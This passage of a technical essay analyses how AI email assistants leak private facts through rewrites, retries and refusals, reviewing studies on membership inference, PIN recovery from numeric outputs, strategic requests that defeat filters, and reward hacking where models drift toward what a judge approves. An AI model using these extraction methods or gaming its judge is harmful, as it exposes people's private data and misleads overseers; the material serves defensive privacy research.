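Rescriber's percentages cover only the 78% of comments in which it found something to change. Over all the comments, its success rates are about 19% and 9%. Its designers built it to remove explicit identifiers, so these results mainly show that its ability to do that doesn't carry over to implied facts. ChatGPT's 50% is more relevant to a requery system, because ChatGPT was told exactly which fact to protect. It still failed on half the comments. The researchers didn't try to improve the prompt, and a current model would probably do better.

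Rewrites often failed because they removed the obvious word but left other clues. One comment described the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of the Munich Residenz. ChatGPT changed the name to "a famous palace" but kept the monarch and the halls, so the location could still be inferred. A participant succeeded by changing the palace to a local ghost-story spot, changing the monarch to a man, and dropping the word "ornate". Another comment revealed that its writer was a taxi driver by mentioning driving people around. A participant changed this to giving people rides, which still described the same job, while ChatGPT succeeded by removing the driving altogether.

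By Bayes' rule, each independent clue multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. If Daniel's six-week absence has a ratio of 15 and a remark about his appointments has a ratio of 10, together they multiply the client's odds by 150. If the rewriter deletes only the remark, the absence still multiplies the odds by 15.

An analysis of 124 of the participants' rewrites supports this. Paraphrasing was the most common strategy and the least successful, working in 37% of cases. Deleting the revealing words worked in 63%, using a more general term in 67%, and making the statement ambiguous in 71%. The researchers chose similar numbers of successes and failures, so these rates are useful for comparing strategies but don't show how often each would work in general. Some rewrites combined several strategies.

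Part of the failure rate may come from correct guesses that rest more on general tendencies than on the text. For example, when Rescriber changed "my wife" to "a family member", the model still concluded that the writer was married, partly because people with families often are. The control that Huang and colleagues used would have subtracted such guesses.

### Answers that a rewrite cannot disguise

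Some questions need such short answers that there is nothing to rewrite. *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines assistants whose operators had put a few worked examples in the prompt. A membership inference attack tries to establish whether a certain record was among those examples. If the examples came from patient records, learning that someone's record was among them would reveal that the person was a patient.

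One of their attacks gave the model the first three words of a record and compared its continuation with the rest of the record. A close match suggested that the record was in the prompt. As a defence, the researchers had GPT-3.5 reword every output before release. This consistently weakened the attack, because the reworded continuations matched the record less closely.

Rewording did nothing against two other attacks. One asked the model a yes-or-no question: had it seen the record? The other worked even when the system could only return a label from a fixed list. It repeatedly presented the record with a wrong label and counted the repetitions needed before the model accepted that label. More repetitions were needed when the correct label was in the model's prompt. A rewriter can't change a yes or a label without making the answer false.

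The researchers measured success as advantage, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. When they combined rewording with a secrecy instruction and replaced the real examples with synthetic ones, the advantage of their strongest attack fell from 0.59 to 0.11, or from about 80% accuracy to 56%. But some of the synthetic examples were gibberish, which would be little help to an assistant. The models were GPT-3.5 and older or smaller ones, so the exact figures are out of date. On GPT-3.5, the direct question already did little better than chance.

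Rewording can't hide some answers, whichever model does it. If the client asks whether Daniel is off sick and the assistant's draft says yes, changing it to "That's right" gives the client the same information. The system has to withhold the answer, but a refusal can also reveal it if the assistant refuses only when the answer is yes.

### Rewriting against a simulated reader

A rewriter that works alone has to guess which details are revealing. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, let a second model find them by playing the attacker. Their method, adversarial anonymisation, works as follows:

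1. An inference model reads the text and tries to work out each protected attribute, giving its reasons.
2. A rewriter receives the text and these inferences, and removes or generalises the details behind them.
3. The inference model attacks the new text, without seeing the earlier versions.
4. The process stops when the inference model can infer nothing more, or after a fixed number of rounds.

A GPT-4 attacker inferred 86.7% of the attributes from the original comments of 426 Reddit users, and 66.3% after the Microsoft tool masked the text. The share fell to 45.3% after three rounds of adversarial anonymisation with GPT-4 and to 41.6% after five. When GPT-4 rewrote the text for five rounds without the attacker's feedback, the share was about ten percentage points higher than with feedback. A model built only to paraphrase gave little protection.

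Some of the remaining 41.6% comes from guesses based on general tendencies rather than from anything the text discloses. If someone writes about shades of lipstick, an attacker will usually guess that the writer is a woman, even after the rewriter has removed every direct reference to her sex. Staab, Vero and colleagues found that the attacker's correct guesses relied more on such tendencies, and less on evidence in the text, as the rounds went on. Precise facts were also easier to hide than broad ones. After three rounds, the attacker inferred the city in 1.3% of the cases labelled with a city, and the country in 46.1% of the cases labelled with a country.

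In the main test, GPT-4 served as the simulated attacker, the rewriter and the final attacker. The researchers also tried other final attackers and considered the results representative. But they warn that a more capable attacker, or one with more background knowledge, might still succeed.

An attacker with web search has much more background knowledge. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested defences against such attackers on 53 real interview transcripts whose speakers an earlier AI agent had identified. Their method, AURA, starts from the eight attributes of the 2023 study. A model with web search reads the transcript and adds any other details that could identify the speaker. AURA then runs the infer-and-rewrite rounds, but only to find which passages they change. It masks those passages in the original and has a model write several sets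 of replacements. A simulated attacker scores each set for how much it reveals, and another model scores it for how much useful content it loses. AURA chooses a set mainly by the attacker's score.

The table gives the number of transcripts, out of 53, whose speaker each attacker still identified. "Facts kept" is the share of useful combinations of facts that a judge model could still recover. The AURA rows use GPT-4.1.

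| Method | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio, which masks names and similar details | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instruction | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, short instruction | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| Adversarial anonymisation | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight fixed attributes | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7% |
| AURA, with added attributes | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72.0% |

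The detailed instruction specified what to preserve as well as what to change, and its rewrites exposed about twice as many people as those from the short instruction. A model rewriting the manager's email must likewise keep the project update while hiding Daniel's illness, and the more of the original it keeps, the more clues are likely to survive.

AURA improved privacy mostly by widening the list of things the simulated attacker looked for. When limited to the same eight attributes as the older method, it protected people about as well but kept more of the useful facts. An unusual research project can identify a scientist without obvious details such as age or occupation, and a simulated attacker that doesn't look for the project won't prompt the rewriter to change it.

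The result also varied with the attacker. GPT-5.4-mini identified at least as many people as either of the other two attackers under every method in the table. All three are older than the best models of late 2026, and Li and colleagues offer no guarantee against future models. A method that replaces words with random noise prevented every identification at its strictest setting, but it preserved none of the useful facts.

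For the manager's email, a simulated client could read the revised draft and guess why Daniel is away. The guesses would be useful only if the simulated client knew roughly what the real one knows. A simulated client who doesn't know that Daniel runs the testing would see nothing revealing in "our test lead is in treatment until March". Huang and colleagues propose this kind of rewriter for assistants, one that must also keep what the task needs, but they didn't test it. The anonymisation studies also dealt with text that stays fixed once released. Rewriting repeatedly for a requester who presses for details is harder.

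### Secrets that change unrelated outputs

In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) recovered secrets even from text with no visible clues. They put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, told the model not to reveal it, and asked for ten random even numbers. A language model computes the probability of each token from everything in its context, so the PIN slightly changes which numbers the model is likely to produce.

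The attacker has a copy of the model and tests each candidate PIN *s* by placing it in the same prompt. The attacker then calculates how probable the observed list would have been:

score(s) = (1/T) × Σ log Pr(token t | prompt containing s, earlier tokens)

where the sum runs over the *T* tokens of the list. The candidate with the highest score is the best guess. For a single list, this is the calculation from the start of this section with equal priors, except that the attacker reads the probabilities from the model instead of estimating them.

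With four possible PINs and a fifth condition without a PIN, one list was enough to identify the correct condition in 77.2% of 250 trials, compared with 20% by chance. The rate stayed above 73% when the researchers excluded every list that contained the PIN, its digits in another order, or a number differing from it by one digit. Using about 20 of the remaining lists per PIN, they recovered 24 of 50 PINs exactly, where each PIN had 10,000 possible values.

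The attacker must have the model's weights, know the prompt's exact wording or something close to it, and know that the secret is a four-digit number. Scoring the lists with a different family of models worked much less well. The attack also needs output that is partly random. When the researchers asked for numbers from 1 to 10, the lists were nearly identical whatever the PIN, and accuracy fell to 20%. Both the secret and the task were numerical, and the study didn't test ordinary prose.

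The attack in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) does not need the model's weights. The attacker queries the same commercial model many times with contexts the attacker has made, and trains a small model to recognise how the outputs differ. Under the best conditions, the small model recovered two-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro every time, using lists of numbers and similar harmless outputs. The researchers attribute much of this to avoidance: a model told to protect a number tends not to produce it, which makes the number's absence noticeable.

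They also tested ordinary language by training a model to tell from Claude Opus 4.6's answers to routine tasks whether a particular memory about the user, such as a health condition, had been in Claude's context. The trained model's detection rate minus its false alarm rate was 0.319, compared with 0.058 for a language model that looked for the memory in the text. At the same 2.4% false alarm rate, the trained model detected 14.0% of the memories and the language model 8.2%. The signal is therefore real but weak, and the test covered one user's profile.

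The two studies differ on whether stronger instructions help. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that telling Qwen3-8B not to let the password affect its numbers reduced identification from 79.2% to 60.0%, and warning it of an audit for leaks reduced it to 44.0%. Fairoze and colleagues found that a long, emphatic confidentiality policy made Claude Opus 4.6 leak far more than a one-line instruction did. The studies used different instructions as well as different models. Asking a model to ignore a secret may reduce the secret's influence, while stressing that the secret needs protection may make the model avoid it more visibly.

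A client with only one email from the manager's assistant is far from able to use either attack, and would learn much more from a careless phrase about Daniel's appointments. Neither study tested outputs that a second model had rewritten. If that model had never seen the secret, it would choose many of the words itself, which should weaken the signal, but the draft it works from would still carry some trace of the secret.

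## How a request to revise can bring the leak back

When the filter rejects a draft that mentions Daniel's chemotherapy, the requery loop asks a model for a new one. The new draft can disclose the same fact for four reasons. The rewriter may still have Daniel's email in its context. The client is still asking for the reason for the delay. The rejection message may name the illness that the new draft must leave out. The loop also releases the first draft that passes, so every retry is another chance for a leak to get past the filter.

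### The fact and the question remain

A rewriter that continues the original session can read Daniel's email, the rejected draft and the filter's objection. An instruction to leave out the illness doesn't remove it from the model's computation. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers can still recover a concept from a model's internal state after telling the model to suppress it. The concept was easier to recover when the model mentioned it openly, and far harder when it had never come up.

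This influence can also show in the text. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave seven models a secret word, told them not to reveal or hint at it, and asked for a short story. No story contained the word, but a second model asked to choose which of two stories went with a given secret was right up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It named the exact word for 45 of 210 stories when allowed 20 guesses.

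When the researchers then told the models to avoid every theme and image associated with the secret, the second model named the word for only 2 of 210 stories. But six of the seven models avoided the secret so strongly that the reader picked the wrong story more often than chance, which is also a clue. A rejection message acts like this stronger instruction and will usually remove the obvious hints, but an email that explains every change except Daniel's absence may draw attention to the gap. A short status update leaves little room for subtler patterns. Short jokes showed no leakage, and only one of five models leaked in formal essays.

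The client's wording also affects every retry. A request for the reason behind each change, with supporting evidence, encourages the model to mention the illness in the second draft as strongly as in the first. Moving the revision to a separate model doesn't solve this by itself. The rewriter in Cai and colleagues' design can't search the mailbox, but it receives the instruction behind the email along with the draft, so wording intended to draw out details reaches it too.

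Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured this pull on a small scale. The study gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, 2,500 questions with one natural one-word answer each, and forbade that answer by name. If P₀ is the probability that the model gives the answer when nothing forbids it, the chance that it breaks the rule is approximately

Pr(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 P₀))

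The model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when P₀ was below 0.2 and in 44% when it was 0.8 or more. The question "Why is testing late?" creates the same kind of pressure, because the true answer is the chemotherapy. This pressure makes each new draft in a revision loop more likely to violate the constraint in some form, even though current large models follow such rules much more reliably and a string match would catch the forbidden word itself.

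### Feedback that names the secret

The requester normally never sees the rejection message, so the danger is its effect on the rewriter. A message that identifies the illness shows the rewriter what to remove, but it also repeats the secret just before the model starts writing. In Rana's experiment, forbidding a word by name usually made the model less likely to use it. But the prohibition raised the word's probability in 27% of the cases where the model used the word anyway, compared with 13% of the cases where it didn't.

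With a separate rewriter, the filter's message can supply information that the draft did not contain. Suppose the draft attributes the delay to "Daniel's treatment", and a filter with access to the mailbox sends a message saying that this implies chemotherapy. The message reveals the kind of treatment to the rewriter.

*1-2-3 Check* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared telling a model which facts are private with withholding those facts from it. One model extracted the events of a meeting, a second classified each as private or public, and a third wrote a summary for someone who was not supposed to learn the private ones. The second model passed on either all the events, with the private ones marked, or only the public ones.

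| Writer's information | Llama-3.1-70B, private parts marked | Llama-3.1-70B, public parts only | GPT-4o, private parts marked | GPT-4o, public parts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the meeting transcript | 24.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| Without the transcript | 13.0% | 9.0% | 8.5% | 15.0% |

The figures are the average share of summaries that leaked the secret. Naming the private facts made Llama leak more and GPT-4o leak less, apparently because GPT-4o used them as a list of things to omit. GPT-4o's 15.0% in the last cell must come from private facts that the classifier wrongly passed as public, since the writer saw neither the transcript nor the parts marked private. The margins of error reach seven percentage points and both models are old, so the table is weak evidence about current models, but it is a reason to test feedback on the model in use.

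### Revisions that mention what they removed

A model can remove a fact from an email and then disclose it when describing the edit. If the model writes "I have removed the reference to Daniel's chemotherapy" above the new draft, and the system sends the whole reply, the client still learns about the chemotherapy.

Zhang, Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *Nothing to See Here*, call such statements revision traces. They found traces in 2,363 of 26,753 revised replies (8.8%) in three public collections of conversations. They then built a benchmark of 100 tasks in which a user asks for an item in a document and later withdraws it. Across six models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 56.9% of the revised replies in ordinary conversations mentioned the change. A second model given only the revised reply could identify the withdrawn item in 13.7% of cases. When the models worked as agents with files,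 the figures were 50.3% and 13.4%.

The controls come close to isolating the effect of having drafted the secret first. In 794 matched sets, the reader identified the item in 14.7% of replies when the user had asked for it and then withdrawn the request. The rate was 4.3% or 5.9%, depending on when the user ruled the item out, in conversations that had the same final requirement but no earlier request to include it. Most of the leaks came from the replies' mentions of the edit. Deleting the sentence about the edit reduced the number of identified items from 303 to 24 in 1,239 replies, while deleting an unrelated sentence of similar length left 293.

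Most traces appeared in remarks before or after the document. Only 4.6% of the conversational replies and 13.8% of the agents' replies had one in the document itself, so a system that sends only the body of the email would leave out most traces. Telling four of the models that the recipient would see the entire reply was less effective, reducing the share of replies with traces from 59.8% to 36.4%.

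In this study, a user asked for the change and no filter checked the result. A filter would probably catch a note that names the chemotherapy, but it might well pass "I removed the medical detail", which reveals to the client that a medical detail exists without stating it.

### How retries multiply the filter's misses

The loop can leak more even if the rewriter is no worse than the original model and the feedback has no effect at all. Let *v* be the probability that a draft violates the privacy constraint, *m* the filter's miss rate and *f* its false alarm rate. Each draft then has three possible outcomes:

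- the filter passes a leaking draft, with probability vm
- the filter passes a harmless draft, with probability (1 − v)(1 − f)
- the filter rejects the draft, with the remaining probability r = 1 − vm − (1 − v)(1 − f)

If the first rejection ends the request, the client receives a leaking email with probability vm. If the system allows a second draft, it reaches that draft with probability r, and the second draft again leaks with probability vm. For up to *k* drafts, the total is

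vm × (1 + r + r² + … + r^(k−1)) = vm × (1 − r^k) / (1 − r)

With unlimited retries, r^k shrinks to zero, leaving

vm / (vm + (1 − v)(1 − f))

This assumes that, for a given request, the drafts and the filter's errors are independent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) makes the same assumption in its formula for choosing among accepted answers. The following table uses invented rates as an illustration. A strategic request makes 90% of drafts violate the constraint, and a fairly good filter misses 5% of violations and wrongly rejects 2% of harmless drafts.

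| Rule | Client gets a leaking email | Client gets a harmless email | Client gets nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block at the first rejection | 4.5% | 9.8% | 85.7% |
| Up to three drafts | 11.7% | 25.4% | 62.9% |
| Unlimited drafts | 31.5% | 68.5% | 0% |

In every row, 31.5% of the emails that the client receives leak. When the client would otherwise receive nothing, retrying produces more emails from the same source. Harmful emails therefore increase in proportion to useful ones, but a released email is no more likely to leak.

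Each extra draft results in a harmless email with probability 0.098 and a leak with probability 0.045. So if a leak does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as a harmless email does good, each extra draft makes the expected result worse, and the system should block at the first rejection.

The share of drafts that violate the constraint matters even more. If an ordinary request makes only 10% of drafts violate it, the same filter leaks in 0.50% of cases with blocking and 0.56% with unlimited retries. Retrying therefore adds almost no risk for honest clients, but it multiplies the leak rate by seven for a client who has learned to word requests so that more drafts violate the constraint.

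*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports the same limit in programming. Models wrote programs until one passed a standard set of tests, and the researchers then checked the accepted programs with a more thorough set. More attempts could not lower the share of wrong programs that a given task's tests would accept. Across a whole benchmark, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy tasks early and later attempts were on the hard ones. When the researchers counted the harm of a wrong program as four times the benefit of a correct one, the best maximum was five attempts or fewer for all four models shown. When they weighted the harm heavily enough, the best maximum was zero.

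The same sorting would happen in a mailbox. If half the requests were ordinary and half strategic, with the rates used above, 4.9% of the emails released at the first attempt would leak. The share would rise to 17.6% at the second attempt and 28.5% at the third, because by then most of the remaining requests would be strategic.

*Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) shows how large the problem can be when the check is weak. Two small models retried 72 tasks until an answer passed a set of public checks. Of the accepted answers, 25 of 69 from one model and 11 of 62 from the other then failed final tests that were not used in the loop. The public checks rejected no answer that would have passed the final tests, so they made only the dangerous kind of error, accepting a bad answer.

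### When feedback changes the next draft

Real retries are not independent, since the rejection normally gives the rewriter some information. Suppose the first draft is as before, but feedback reduces the probability of a violation to 50% for the second and third drafts. If the filter still misses 5% of violations, the total leak rate after three drafts is 7.7%. That is lower than the 11.7% with independent drafts but higher than the 4.5% with blocking. About 80% of clients receive an email, compared with 14% with blocking.

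Now suppose that the filter misses 30% of the violations in revised drafts. The leak rate rises to 22.0%, nearly twice the rate without useful feedback. These rates are invented too, but they show why the miss rate on revised drafts matters. In this example, feedback stops helping once that rate exceeds about 11.5%. A higher miss rate is plausible because the rewriter works on the passages that the filter flagged, so the remaining leaks will tend to be those that the filter is bad at detecting, such as a hint about appointments.

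Feedback can also fail simply because the rewriter repeats itself. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a system that checks agents' actions against formally verified rules. When refusals came without an explanation, the smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, made 271 blocked attempts at only 141 distinct actions. With explanations, it made 144 attempts at 104 actions. Some refused actions could later be completed properly, for example after the agent obtained a missing confirmation. Across five models, explanations raised the share of refused actions completed this way from 5.5% to 9.1%, but most were still never completed properly.

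Repetition is harmless if the filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, but a language model used as a filter may not. If it has an independent 5% chance of passing the same leaking draft each time, the draft has a 14% chance of getting through in three attempts and a 64% chance in 20. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns of the same effect in software testing, where a pipeline that repeats an unreliable check until it passes will fill up with work that passed by luck.

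A false alarm creates a different risk, because the rewriter may spoil a draft that was fine. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) gives the condition under which retrying flagged answers does more good than harm. If N answers are flagged, the number of correct answers changes by

Δ = N × (πR − (1 − π)D)

where π is the share of flags that are right, R the share of bad answers that a retry repairs, and D the share of good answers that it spoils. In the strategic example, 99.8% of the rejected drafts really do violate the constraint, so D hardly matters. If only 2% of drafts do so, as might be true of routine mail, the same filter is right about just 49% of the drafts it rejects. The rewriter then handles as many harmless drafts as bad ones, and each harmless one can lose its date or gain a revealing explanation.

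Models often spoil answers when they have no reliable guide to what is wrong. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of questions in materials science, five models reviewed their own answers without outside help. They made 342 answers worse and 233 better. When a wrong answer stayed wrong, the model had most often repeated it.

Feedback from a reader who points out the clue works much better. *AgentStealth* (2025) describes a comment by a woman who mentions travelling with her husband. The first revision changed "husband" to "partner", and a simulated attacker still inferred that she was in a relationship. After a second revision, the attacker could no longer infer this with confidence. Staab and colleagues tested adversarial anonymisation, which uses the same kind of feedback. GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B kept improving from round to round, but Yi-34B, a weaker model, struggled with two of the four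 attributes examined.

These are the best results for repeated revision, but they come from a favourable setting. The simulated attacker tries to make the same inferences that the final test counts, and the rewriter receives only the text it is revising. In the manager's assistant, the rewriter may also have access to the mailbox and a request for more detail, and the filter may check for disclosures without trying to infer anything.

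### The loop tested on 149 emails

Cai and colleagues ran the test closest to the client's email. They used 149 tasks from the live-tool benchmark that Wang and colleagues built for PrivacyChecker. The simulated mail and notes contained 480 sensitive items, and each task had an ordinary version and a strategic one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the emails and, with a different prompt, acted as the filter.

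The researchers compared three mechanisms. The ordinary loop returned each rejected draft to the model that wrote it. In the second mechanism, a small Gemma model running locally edited every draft, and the system sent the result without filtering it. In the third, Gemma edited every draft before the filter first checked it, and the system returned rejected drafts to Gemma.

| Measure | Request | Ordinary loop | Rewriter only | Rewriter, then filter |
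|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak rate | Ordinary | 11.41% | 5.37% | 4.03% |
| Leak rate | Strategic | 28.19% | 21.48% | 18.79% |
| Repair rounds per task | Ordinary | 0.12 | none | 0.00 |
| Repair rounds per task | Strategic | 1.52 | none | 0.04 |
| Remote tokens, millions | Ordinary | 8.73 | 5.40 | 7.19 |
| Remote tokens, millions | Strategic | 11.54 | 5.31 | 7.32 |
| Usable emails | Ordinary | 85.2% | 89.9% | 92.6% |
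| Usable emails | Strategic | 99.3% | 98.7% | 100.0% |

A task counts as a leak if the final email reveals at least one sensitive item, even by paraphrase or strong implication. Remote tokens are the ones DeepSeek processes, which the operator pays for. Gemma processed another 1.1 to 1.2 million tokens locally in each run that used it. The usable rates for strategic requests cover only the legitimate part of the task, so they aren't comparable with the rates for ordinary requests.

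Strategic requests defeated the ordinary loop in 42 of 149 tasks, up from 17. Repair rounds also rose more than twelvefold and remote tokens by 32%, mainly because each retry continued a session that already contained the earlier drafts, the filter's comments and the results of mailbox searches. A requester can therefore raise the operator's costs even when the filter catches every leak.

The separate rewriter avoided nearly all of this extra work, and strategic requests increased the combined mechanism's remote tokens by only 2%. Under those requests, the combined mechanism also produced fewer leaking emails, 28 (18.79%) against the ordinary loop's 42. That difference is about as large as chance could produce if the two runs were independent. The difference for ordinary requests, 6 leaks against 17, is stronger evidence that the combined mechanism leaks less.

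The repair counts also give a rough estimate of how often the filter missed a leak. In the combined mechanism, 0.04 rounds per task comes to about six rejections in 149 tasks, while 28 leaking emails passed. Even if all six rejections were correct, the filter missed more than 80% of the leaking drafts that Gemma had edited. In the ordinary loop, the reported rounds and filter calls imply between 118 and 226 rejections alongside 42 leaks, so the same assumption gives a miss rate of 16% to 26%. This is a range because the reported counts are not fully consistent. An average of 1.52 repair rounds per task should mean about 2.52 filter calls, but the reported average was 1.79. Even at the top of the range, the miss rate is far lower than in the combined mechanism.

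This suggests that Gemma reduced the leak rate by producing fewer leaking drafts, and that the filter caught few of the remaining leaks. It is also the best available support for the pessimistic calculation above, which assumes that revised drafts are harder to check. But the evaluator may just have been stricter than the filter, because only the evaluator had the list of sensitive items.

The final check clearly helped in some cases. In one, a strategic request concerned a student's health. Gemma alone removed the explicit terms but kept references to respiratory care, environmental triggers and clearance for activities, and the evaluator could reconstruct two of the three private facts from these. The combined mechanism produced an email about general care and school participation that revealed none of the three.

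Gemma's success depended heavily on its instructions. Before each edit, the system built what Cai and colleagues call an information-release contract from the user's instruction and the draft. The contract lists what the email must preserve, what the rewriter must generalise, which kinds of new fact it must not add, and what form the answer should take. It does not draw on the benchmark's list of secrets. To test it, the researchers gave Gemma the same original drafts with different instructions:

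| Instructions to Gemma | Leak rate, ordinary requests | Leak rate, strategic requests |
|---|---|---|
| General request to reduce privacy leakage | 7.38% | 32.21% |
| Full contract | 4.70% | 14.77% |
| Contract without the required content and form | 5.37% | 15.44% |

With only a general request, the separate rewriter leaked slightly more under strategic requests than the ordinary loop had, so using a different model does not by itself prevent leaks. Removing the fields for required content and form added one leaking email in each condition, too few to show an effect. The full contract also leaked less here than in the live run without a filter (14.77% compared with 21.48%), although both started from the same drafts. The prompts differed, and the gap of ten emails shows how much such details can change the result.

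The study's evidence on requerying is limited in two ways. The evaluator belongs to the same model family as the filter, so both may overlook the same leaks, and the researchers checked some judgments by hand but ran no formal human evaluation. More importantly, none of the three mechanisms blocks at the first rejection, so the 28.19% can't be divided into leaks that the filter would have missed on the first draft and leaks that reached the client only because the system asked again.

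### Drift toward the judge

The calculation uses a fixed miss rate for the filter on each kind of draft. That rate may also rise over repeated revisions, as feedback steers the rewriter toward wording the filter accepts.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration with college application essays. GPT-3.5 acted as both author and judge for five rounds of revision. The judge scored the revised essays much higher than human graders did, and in the last round the human scores fell while the judge's stayed level. A second copy of the judge, given each essay without the earlier exchange, produced scores that stayed close to the human ones. The gap between the original judge's scores and the human scores was clear when the author and judge were given the same number of earlier rounds, but statistically insignificant when the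 numbers differed. It was smaller with GPT-4.

Both models are long out of date, but newer judges can still approve wrong answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on the verdicts of a judge that had no answer key. The judge's pass rate for their answers to mathematics problems rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%. Even when judges from three model families had to agree, they accepted 55% of the errors. Training changes a model permanently over many examples, so it exerts far more pressure than three rounds of revision. The result suggests that answers in a requery loop could drift toward satisfying the judge without becoming more correct, but it provides little evidence of how fast this would happen.

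Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on several months of running such loops in production, mostly for reviewing contracts. In one case, a model repeatedly rewrote a reviewing model's instructions to improve its score. The rewrites added vocabulary that the judge favoured, and the pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the reviewing model had become no better at finding defects.

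The system also had a retry loop much like the one in this example. If the judge rejected a proposed change, the model could revise it up to three times with the earlier objections in view. Wahi warns that a change accepted on the third attempt may be no better than the first, only better suited to that judge. Across all the runs, automatic checks before and after the judge's review stopped or reversed 13 changes. The judge had approved six of these, all of which made performance worse, and one cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The report doesn't separate changes approved at once from those approved after a retry, so the specific danger of retrying remains a well-founded suspicion. Most of the test sets were also small, and all the models came from one family.

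A privacy filter has an advantage over a judge of essays because the easiest way to pass it may also be the right one. Cutting more text will usually both get the reply past the filter and protect the person concerned. Drift becomes more likely when the rewriter must keep as much detail as it can, because its instructions require a useful email or the client has asked for specifics.

### Drafts near the filter's threshold

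Many filters give a draft a score and reject it if the score reaches a threshold. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, argue that the drafts closest to the threshold are the worst ones for a system to produce. Let *t* be the score, with higher values more suspicious, and τ the threshold. The value of passing a draft, U₀(t), falls or stays level as the score rises, and the value of rejecting it, U₁(t), rises or stays level. A well-chosen threshold lies where the two are equal. The system then obtains

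U(t) = max{U₀(t), U₁(t)}

which is lowest at t = τ. Below the threshold, passing the draft is worth at least as much as it would be at τ, and above the threshold the same is true of rejecting it. At τ itself, the filter has the least basis for choosing, and a small error in the score turns a correct decision into a miss or a false alarm.

Ball and Haupt apply this to training. If developers reward a model whenever its output gets past the filter, training doesn't push the output's score any lower once it is just below the threshold. Ball and Haupt instead rewarded four models for outputs that scored far from the threshold on either side, and for usefulness. The average harm rating of the whole system fell for every model, from 0.14 to 0.03 for the largest. The main comparison was with models that had no such training, so it doesn't measure how strongly the usual reward pushes outputs toward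 the threshold.

A requery loop has a similar stopping rule, even though it trains nothing. Suppose a draft must score below 0.5 to pass, and "Daniel is having chemotherapy" scores 0.95. The rewriter changes this to "Daniel is having treatment", which scores 0.70 and fails, then to "Daniel is away for personal reasons and will reply when he feels up to it", which scores 0.48. The loop sends this version, although "we have rearranged the testing schedule" might have scored 0.05. Cai and colleagues instruct their rewriter to make minimal edits, which protects the useful parts of an email but favours drafts that only just pass.

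## What an attacker learns from rejections

Even if the client never sees a rejected draft or a rejection message, it can still learn something from getting no answer, because the assistant is more likely to withhold a reply when the mailbox contains a secret.

### What a missing answer reveals

Suppose Daniel's illness is the only thing the filter protects, and the client initially thinks he has a 2% chance of being seriously ill. The table uses the invented rates from the retry calculation: 90% of drafts leak if Daniel is ill, and the filter has a 5% miss rate and a 2% false alarm rate. If he is healthy, only false alarms can stop the reply.

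| Rule | No answer if Daniel is ill | No answer if he is healthy | Client's belief after getting no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block at the first rejection | 85.7% | 2% | 47% |
| Up to three drafts | 62.9% | 0.0008% | over 99.9% |
| Refuse every question about a colleague's absence | 100% | 100% | 2% |

Retrying makes a final refusal rarer but more revealing, because a harmless draft would hardly ever fail three times by accident. The 99.9% figure assumes that false alarms are independent. If a filter that wrongly rejects one harmless draft also rejects every revision of it, the client's belief rises only to 39%. A client who gets no reply may also think the manager is busy. An automatic notice that the system has withheld a reply would remove that doubt.

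Under the last rule, the client learns nothing from the refusal because it would be the same whether Daniel was ill or healthy. Computer scientists found this remedy while studying databases.

### Refusals that depend on the secret

Some databases hold private values but answer questions about groups, such as the sum or the maximum of several people's values. A query auditor is a program that checks each question first and refuses to answer if the answer, combined with earlier ones, would reveal one person's value.

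Suppose a questioner has learned that the maximum of four values is 5, and then asks for the maximum of the first three. If one of those three is 5, the answer is 5, and the fourth value remains unknown. If none of them is 5, the answer is lower, which reveals that the fourth value is 5. If an auditor refuses only in the second case, the questioner can infer the fourth value from the refusal.

*Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides by Shmatikov, gives two more examples, both from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. In one, the sum of three numbers is 15 and the auditor refuses to give their maximum. An attacker can then work out that all three are 5. Any other combination would have a maximum above 5, and the auditor could have given it without revealing which number was the largest.

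In the other example, every value lies between 0 and 100, and the auditor must not let anyone learn a value to within 1. The first question asks for the sum of the first two values, and the auditor refuses to answer. Only a sum near 0 or near 200 would reveal a value that precisely, so the questioner can infer that both values are close to 0 or both are close to 100. The auditor then gives an answer that looks harmless, that the second and third values add up to 50. This rules out a second value close to 100, so the questioner learns that the first two values are near 0 and the third is near 50.

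To prevent this, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, proposed that the auditor decide without using the true answer:

decision = a function of (q₁, …, qₜ; a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

where qₜ is the new question and the other terms are the earlier questions and answers. The questioner knows all of these and could run the same calculation, so a refusal adds nothing to what the questioner already knows. The word "simulatable" refers to this: a program without access to the data could reproduce every decision.

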